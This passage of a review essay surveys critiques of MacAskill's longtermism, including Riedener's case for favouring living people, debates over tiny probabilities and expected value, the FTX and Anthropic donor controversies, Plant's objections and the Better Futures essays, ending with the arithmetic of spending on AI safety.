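The first is authenticity. Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne, realises that she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. Something is wrong with her life because she has organised it around a value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks we are in a similar position with the far future. Our descendants might sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them, and we couldn't appreciate why that was good. We don't know which goods they will have,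 so we can only try to promote whatever turns out to be good for them. Someone who gives to Oxfam doesn't know exactly whom the money will help, but knows what friendship and achievement are like.

Riedener's other reason concerns meaning. In his example, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she raises with great care. When Egan meets Imani fifty years later, he says that her good life gives his as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener thinks Egan is wrong, because Imani's virtues and interests reflect Djamila's character and efforts and have little to do with Egan's. He argues that we are like Egan in relation to people in a million years, since countless events we can't control would shape their lives.

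Both arguments assume that far-future lives will be radically different from ours, and that a good life consists at least partly of things such as friendship and virtue, whether or not they bring pleasure. Riedener accepts that if pleasure were all that mattered, we could care about it authentically however far in the future it occurred. His case also seems weaker for suffering, since we can want to spare future people agony without understanding their art. It isn't obvious how the argument applies to the United States, since a government doesn't have a life to make authentic or meaningful.

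### Extra weight or absolute priority?

If Riedener is right that living strangers count for more, they could have extra weight, so that one of them counts as much as some fixed number of far-future people, or absolute priority, so that no number of far-future people could outweigh them.

Giving extra weight to people alive now may not be enough to put them first. Riedener imagines a septillion (10²⁴) future people. With a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting all of them, we would affect a quadrillion in expectation. If each counted for a hundred-thousandth as much as a living person, that quadrillion would still count as much as ten billion living people, more than two hundred times the population of Ukraine.

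But the result depends heavily on the numbers. With MacAskill's eighty trillion future people, the same tiny chance affects only 80,000 in expectation, so the Ukrainians would outnumber them without any discount. If the chance were one in a million, the figure would be 80 million, and counting each living person slightly more than twice would be enough to put the Ukrainians first. Giving living people extra weight is usually enough to put them first unless the future population is astronomically large or we can change its prospects by more than a tiny amount.

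Riedener doesn't think our concern for Ukrainians should depend on this arithmetic. He argues that living people should sometimes have absolute priority, because a life in which every choice served the far future would be alienating however many people were at stake. But he very much doubts that this priority is always warranted, and he thinks we should spend much more on the long-term future than we do now.

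That position is a problem for strong longtermism, but it fits the claim MacAskill makes in his book. It also supports Emba less than she might want, because Riedener uses "contemporaries" to mean anyone living now or in the next couple of hundred years. Protecting people from a pandemic in 2060 would therefore count as caring for contemporaries. His argument gives us good reason to keep helping people in need for their own sake, but no reason to finish helping them before we do anything for the future.

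### Acting for people who can't object

City Journal's reviewer thinks criticising morally questionable systems is hardly difficult or dangerous in the age of social media. This may be true, but it misses Emba's more interesting point. People who receive malaria nets can refuse them, complain about them or tell a researcher they needed something else, whereas a person in the year 5000 can't tell anyone that a project wasted money.

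People who can't speak are also easy to ignore. MacAskill writes of "the tyranny of the present over the future", and Crary notes that he sees longtermism as an extension of movements such as those for civil rights and women's suffrage. She finds the comparison farcical. It does miss an important difference, since suffragettes and civil rights activists spoke for themselves and could correct their allies. But if nobody may act for people who can't speak, climate activists may not act for future generations either. Emba's objection is a good reason to watch longtermists closely, but it doesn't justify ignoring future people.

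Kaspersen and Wallach ask who should make the sacrifices and who gets to decide. Some laboratories create dangerous pathogens to prepare treatments for future pandemics, and people living nearby now bear the risk that a pathogen escapes before a treatment exists. Kaspersen and Wallach quote the biosecurity expert Filippa Lentzos, who says that no rule requires such laboratories to report themselves internationally. Living people could at least have a say in decisions such as whether to create these pathogens.

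Zaitchik's example of a sacrifice is less convincing. A friend of his was helping Indigenous groups in Ecuador resist new oil and mining projects, in protests where two people died. Zaitchik calls this a real-world manifestation of MacAskill's thesis. MacAskill does favour economic growth, but he also wants to leave enough fossil fuel in the ground for survivors of a collapse to rebuild industry.

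Crary extends the complaint to philanthropy in general. Tax exemptions let rich foundations shape public life with money that voters could otherwise have directed, and foundations answer to almost nobody for how they spend it. The objection is serious, but it applies just as much to a foundation that buys malaria nets, although bad results are easier to see when the beneficiaries are alive.

### The donors

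City Journal quotes Emba's description of longtermism as "tailor-made" for elites in technology, finance and philosophy. Kaspersen and Wallach suggest how it might serve a billionaire who has invested in a harmful technology and worries that governments will regulate the harm it does today. He pays to promote thinkers who worry about human extinction, and the public assumes that someone is dealing with the big problem. They say this strategy is particularly evident in AI, but they don't document a case of a donor giving for this reason. Crary's explanation doesn't depend on donors being cynical. She thinks many longtermists are sincere, but that rich people like a philosophy that casts them as saviours and leaves aside how they made their money.

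A donor's motive doesn't show that an argument is false. If a billionaire funds research on engineered pathogens out of vanity, the pathogens are just as dangerous. But motives can affect which arguments people hear, which researchers have jobs and which estimates go unchecked. That is a good reason for independent scrutiny, particularly when a conclusion suits the donor.

The collapse of FTX made this worry much more concrete. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken up "earning to give", making a fortune to donate it, after MacAskill advised him in 2012. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reported in October 2022 that he planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. FTX declared bankruptcy in November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* reports that the FTX Foundation had given out $160 million by September,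 perhaps 50 to 80 per cent of it to longtermist causes. Crary lists about $36 million that the foundation's Future Fund had committed to organisations connected with MacAskill, who advised the fund and resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing.

The scandal is good evidence that leading longtermists depended on a donor they should have examined more carefully, but it has no bearing on whether future people matter. Crary calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow" because she thinks longtermism would be just as corrupt if every donor obeyed the law.

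The argument about donors has moved to Anthropic, an AI company whose early supporters included many effective altruists. Jacobin reports that its public share offering in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had predicted that the offering would bring billions of dollars to effective altruism. Moore, however, thinks it is still uncertain when the money will arrive and how donors will spend it, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his income.

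The potential conflict of interest is more direct than with FTX. Bankman-Fried made his money from cryptocurrency and gave some of it to people worried about AI. Anthropic's shareholders would be giving away money made from AI itself, and some of the researchers they paid might conclude that AI companies should slow down or stop. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is already too close to these companies. Jacobin adds that AI safety can hardly be short of money when Anthropic is worth so much, but this confuses a developer's market value with spending on safety. If the new donors also gave to global health, they would weaken the charge that effective altruists neglect people alive now, though the movement would still depend on AI money.

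## Michael Plant and other reviewers: how much should an uncertain future count?

Even readers who agree that future people matter may doubt that anyone can help them. Setiya describes how a utilitarian could answer that doubt by comparing the expected number of lives saved. In his example, you can either save a million lives today or cut the probability of human extinction by 0.0001 per cent, which is a one-in-a-million chance of saving at least eight trillion future lives. The utilitarian would cut the risk and let the million people die, because cutting the risk saves at least eight million lives in expectation.

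### How small are the probabilities?

The result depends on the chance of success and the number of future people. The table shows how many future lives the gamble saves in expectation, using Setiya's eight trillion people, MacAskill's eighty trillion and Scott Alexander's 50 quadrillion. The alternative in each case is to save one million people for certain.

| Chance of success | 8 trillion people | 80 trillion people | 50 quadrillion people |
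|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8 million | 80 million | 50 billion |
| One in a billion | 8,000 | 80,000 | 50 million |
| One in a trillion | 8 | 80 | 50,000 |

With eight trillion people at stake, the gamble is better than the certain rescue only if its chance of success is above one in eight million. With 50 quadrillion, that threshold drops to one in 50 billion, and nobody can tell a chance that small from one a thousand times smaller.

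MacAskill's own estimates are much higher. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe the Future, he puts the risk that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, plus about 3 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI. He thinks the chance of value lock-in this century is above 10 per cent. He warns that these numbers are extraordinarily uncertain, and he endorses expected value only if we set aside the problem of tiny probabilities of enormous value. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk*, agrees that he doesn't argue from one-in-a-billion chances, and says she knows he doesn't believe in doing so. But she thinks such arguments seem an obvious consequence of a book in which he dwells on the size of the future and says little about the odds of influencing it.

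A 1 per cent risk of disaster is also different from a 1 per cent chance of preventing one. If a billion-dollar programme cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the disaster. Someone who gave $1,000 towards it would have about a one-in-a-billion chance. So MacAskill may have to rely on tiny probabilities to persuade an individual donor, though not to persuade a government. Voters also have a tiny chance of changing the outcome, and most people don't consider voting irrational.

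Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, has a different worry about small probabilities. MacAskill treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which people revise but in practice rarely reduce to zero. Wolfendale fears that however good the argument that godlike AI can't suddenly emerge, some small probability will remain, and multiplying it by trillions of lives will put AI ahead of dangers we understand much better. This problem is serious if people stop lowering their estimates at a conveniently round number such as one in a million, but less so if they let strong evidence reduce an estimate a thousandfold, because the expected value then falls a thousandfold too.

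### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Chappell replies to Setiya that every alternative to expected value also has serious problems. He relies on a proof by Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, which they introduce with a deathbed story. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of an absurdly long life, and you die that night.

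Any theory of how to value risky options must respond in one of three ways:

- A reckless theory favours giving up something certain, however good, for a tiny chance of something big enough. You make all the swaps. In Francis's *Summary* of the paper, the everyday example is borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark to pay towards a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.
- On a timid theory, you may refuse a swap at some point, even if the devil makes the next prize as large as you like and the chance of winning hardly changes. Francis compares this to staying at home and running out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops.
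- On an intransitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before, although the last isn't better than the first. You might prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, in which case the devil could charge you a penny for each swap and bring you back to the ticket you started with.

Expected value theory is reckless if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. A limit avoids this but makes the theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity also has strange results. If extra happy lives matter less as the total approaches a limit, then whether we should take a risk on Earth could depend on how many happy people once lived in a distant galaxy.

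Chappell uses the proof against critics who treat such puzzles as a problem only for utilitarians. He thinks accepting intransitivity means giving up on a coherent account of risk. He hopes to avoid some reckless conclusions but isn't confident that he can. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, Schwitzgebel (2024) says we can do without formal decision theory, and that we can sometimes ignore it without being irrational when it leads to paradox.

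Chappell is right that Setiya can't refute expected value with one uncomfortable example. But the proof shows only that refusing the gamble has some drawback, not that we should accept it. MacAskill also can't set the problem aside as easily as he would like, because his method for dealing with uncertainty about population ethics is much the same as weighing moral theories by expected value. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who weighs theories this way, and gives any credence at all to a reckless one, must choose recklessly.

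### Plant on the three premises

Plant raises four objections, none of which depends on tiny probabilities. The first is that MacAskill's premises don't entail his conclusion. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but it doesn't follow that helping them is a key moral priority. Plant calls this imaginary view "philosopherism" and notes that the same argument could be made for almost any group.

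The parody leaves out how many future people there could be. Philosophers will never outnumber everyone else by ten thousand to one. But a large group still isn't a priority if we can do little for it, so MacAskill needs to compare what we could achieve for different groups. Baggini, in *Save the Children's Children*, explains that the book includes a framework for this, which ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglect. Plant complains that MacAskill never compares longtermism with an obvious rival such as global poverty. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill acknowledged that people could accept longtermism with "a variety of strengths", so a reader can do so without knowing how much money to move to it.

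Plant next objects that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, while most people in the far future are hypothetical. He asks how we can benefit or harm such people, and whether we could harm James Bond. He concedes that Bond is fictional. That difference matters because there will probably be real people in 2200, even though we can't say who. He adds that, because of the non-identity problem, we can't make future lives go better, only cause different people to exist.

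One reader objected with the example of a policy to bury millions of landmines timed to explode in 200 years. The policy would change who is born, so it might be worse for nobody in particular, but it would plainly be wrong. Plant's argument would also apply to the nearer future. A major school reform may affect which children are born twenty years from now, yet hardly anyone concludes that governments cannot help those children.

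Plant has a better case when he criticises MacAskill for calling the premises uncontroversial. "Future people count" sounds obvious if we picture people who will exist anyway, and MacAskill doesn't discuss people whose existence depends on us until his eighth chapter. Wolfendale similarly notices that MacAskill treats the future as fixed when he compares distance in time to distance in space, but as changeable when he argues against neutrality.

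### Has anyone changed the far future?

MacAskill measures the long-term value of a change by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder define significance as the average value of a state of affairs per unit of time, and persistence as how long it lasts. Contingency is how far that value depends on a particular decision. Baggini says that if Britain gave up plastic bags it might never go back, so the change would be persistent but not very significant. Renewable energy, he says, matters more, but it is so efficient that the transition will almost certainly happen anyway, so campaigning for it has low contingency.

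Plant argues that none of MacAskill's historical examples convincingly passes this test. MacAskill discusses the abolition of slavery at most length, and thinks it might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubts this, because campaigners for women's, gay and animal rights all seem to have had similar ideas at around the same time as one another. He generously supposes that the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early. If the world then stays free of slavery for a million years, the change has a persistence of a million years but a contingency of only 0.03 per cent, and the abolitionists get credit for 300 years. Plant considers that a magnificent achievement, but disappointingly short on a million-year view.

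MacAskill could answer that Plant's 300 years is a best guess, and that we should use the expected value instead. If there was a 1 per cent chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years, that chance adds 10,000 years to the abolitionists' expected impact. But if the chance was 0.001 per cent, it adds only ten years, and no historian can tell us which figure is right.

Piper thinks slavery could have lasted decades or centuries longer, but she thinks abolition is justified mostly by what it did for enslaved people, their children and their grandchildren. She readily calls the founding of the United States one of history's biggest longtermist successes, but asks how many people founded governments with similar hopes and failed. If MacAskill counts only the successes, he can't tell us how likely the next attempt is to work. Even the effects of present-day charity are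 hard to measure. GiveWell has spent more than a decade studying deworming medicine for children, and Piper reports that its estimates have become only a little more precise.

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion, according to a summary of *The scope of longtermism*. Few events have been shown to have persistent long-term effects, and those that have tended to have large short-term effects as well. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. If an action is as likely to do great harm as great good, its good and bad effects cancel out in expectation, however many people they affect.

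Plant accepts that past failures would matter less if something were different now. MacAskill points to advanced AI, which could make today's values last, but Plant suspects special pleading, since people always think their own time is special. He adds that MacAskill has argued against the idea that we live at the "hinge of history". MacAskill replies in the End Notes that his earlier paper rejects the claim that ours is the most influential time ever, but that he still thinks there is a very strong case that it is enormously influential. For example, the economy has grown by more than 1 per cent a year for only about 250 years, and he doubts that it can keep doing so for thousands more.

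This is good evidence that our time is unusual, but we may still be unable to steer it. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill compares society to molten glass without measuring how malleable it is. Elsewhere MacAskill describes a single global culture, which suggests that society has already started to become harder to change. MacAskill also claims that AI could preserve values for millions of years, citing a paper that imagines most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up an institution to do it. Schliesser calls this a utopian faith in world peace, but he overlooks the possibility that one country or company could get so far ahead in AI that it wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

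Schliesser's doubts about the economics are stronger. MacAskill draws on the economist Chad Jones to argue that growth will stagnate as populations shrink, but Jones wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Small mistakes in such a model would grow over centuries. Schliesser adds that longtermists have appointed themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's consent, and that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting values came from conquest. MacAskill mainly wants to stop anyone from locking in values too early, but someone would still have to decide when it is too early.

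### Acting without a forecast

Regina Rini compares longtermists to Pleistocene chieftains who set aside sharpened flint for our spears. The chieftains didn't foresee that we wouldn't need spears. As Wolfendale explains, Rini's point is that we don't know what the possible outcomes are, so we can't assign them probabilities.

MacAskill partly agrees. He says that someone born in 1500 who wanted to improve our lives would have had little idea what to do. He therefore recommends actions that are good in a wide range of futures, keeping options open and learning more. In the End Notes he adds that we should sometimes choose an action that looks worse on a naive calculation of expected value, because we are bad at such calculations. This is a sensible answer to Rini, because a chieftain who kept the peace and taught children to make tools might have helped us without imagining our needs.

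City Journal's reviewer adds that not knowing how likely an asteroid strike is doesn't give us a reason to ignore it. Almost every political project relies on predictions and so faces the same uncertainty. The reviewer also argues that we can make broad predictions, since an asteroid impact would obviously make extinction more likely, and suggests promoting science education, which could help with both asteroids and pandemics. These replies work well for extinction, because we can know it would be permanent without forecasting the next million years. They are less helpful for someone trying to improve humanity's values, who must also predict that the improvement will last.

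The reviewer's remaining reply is that if the future matters more than the present, even a small chance of helping it is worth more than a big chance of helping people now. That doesn't follow, because the chance can be too small. With eight trillion future people, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, much less than a certain rescue of one million.

Plant's last objection is that MacAskill's cautious advice makes longtermism less revolutionary, because we already have reasons to prevent pandemics and wars, protect liberal institutions and make AI safe. Baggini also finds that MacAskill's programme works through short-term goals, although he objects to what he calls its "Olympian" demand for equal concern. MacAskill reassures readers that if 99 per cent of us died, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC,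 and would still have modern knowledge. Baggini replies that this makes him less worried about the long run, and that his worry is the coming century.

But longtermist priorities sometimes differ from those of someone concerned only with people alive now. MacAskill's End Notes recommend bunkers to help humanity survive a global catastrophe, but these would do little for the billions of people outside them. Saving fossil fuels for the survivors is another example. He puts the chance of recovering from a collapse to preindustrial technology at 95 per cent or more, but below 90 per cent if we have used up the fuels that are easy to reach. Someone concerned only with people alive now would care much less about that difference. Even when the priorities are the same, longtermism can change how much we spend on them.

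### Do the "Better Futures" essays answer Plant?

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which we survive is about as important as making sure we survive. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) gives the underlying model, in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F, where S is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century and F is how good we expect the future to be if we do.

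Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 90 per cent, and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 10 per cent of the best we could achieve. The expected value is then 9 per cent of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise it only to 10 per cent, while doubling F would raise it to 18 per cent. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill says that work on flourishing has greater scale and is more neglected than work on survival, but is probably less tractable. He had made a similar suggestion in the End Notes to his book, where he put the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1 per cent of the best possible future.

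The essays make longtermism depend less on creating happy people. Someone who is neutral about extra lives can still want whoever lives in the future to live well. The essays also respond to Plant's question about what is different now. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses the objection that the effects of our actions will "wash out" over time. MacAskill's candidates for lasting change include AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He isn't very confident that any of these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

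None of this could be the historical example Plant wanted, because nobody has built such institutions or beings before. The essays also compare flourishing with survival, whereas Plant asked for a comparison with causes such as global poverty. They do give a better answer to his complaint that longtermism changes little in practice, since few people concerned with the present are working on the rules for settling space. But the further MacAskill's priorities move from ordinary concerns, the more he has to rely on predictions nobody can check. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), he agreed that more people will support preventing extinction than longtermist attempts to change humanity's trajectory.

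### Advanced AI as a present concern

OpenAI released GPT-4 between the book's publication and Plant's review, and Plant remarked that advanced AI now seemed "a very present concern". In his 2022 End Notes, MacAskill had been more enthusiastic about building up resources for later decades than about policy work that would matter only if artificial general intelligence came soon.

Piper writes that most longtermists put the risk of losing control to AI well above MacAskill's 3 per cent. Many of those working on extinction risks care deeply about the trillions of people who might come later, but they expect the disasters they are trying to prevent within the next hundred years. Such a disaster could kill people alive today, who therefore have their own reasons to want AI to be safe.

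This makes it much easier to justify work on AI safety without counting future generations. Suppose $1 billion spent on malaria nets would save 200,000 lives, at $5,000 each. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, spending it on AI safety would do as much good if it cut the risk of extinction by one in 40,000. If we also count eighty trillion future people, a cut of about one in 400 million would be enough. Anyone who thinks the true reduction lies between those two figures still has to decide how much future people count.

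But the interests of present and future people could conflict over how long to wait for advanced AI. Suppose that 100 million people whom new medicines could have saved would die during a ten-year delay. If only people alive now count, the delay would be worthwhile when it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. If eighty trillion future people also count, a cut of about one in 800,000 would justify it. A longtermist could therefore ask people who are ill today to wait for a very small improvement in everyone else's odds.
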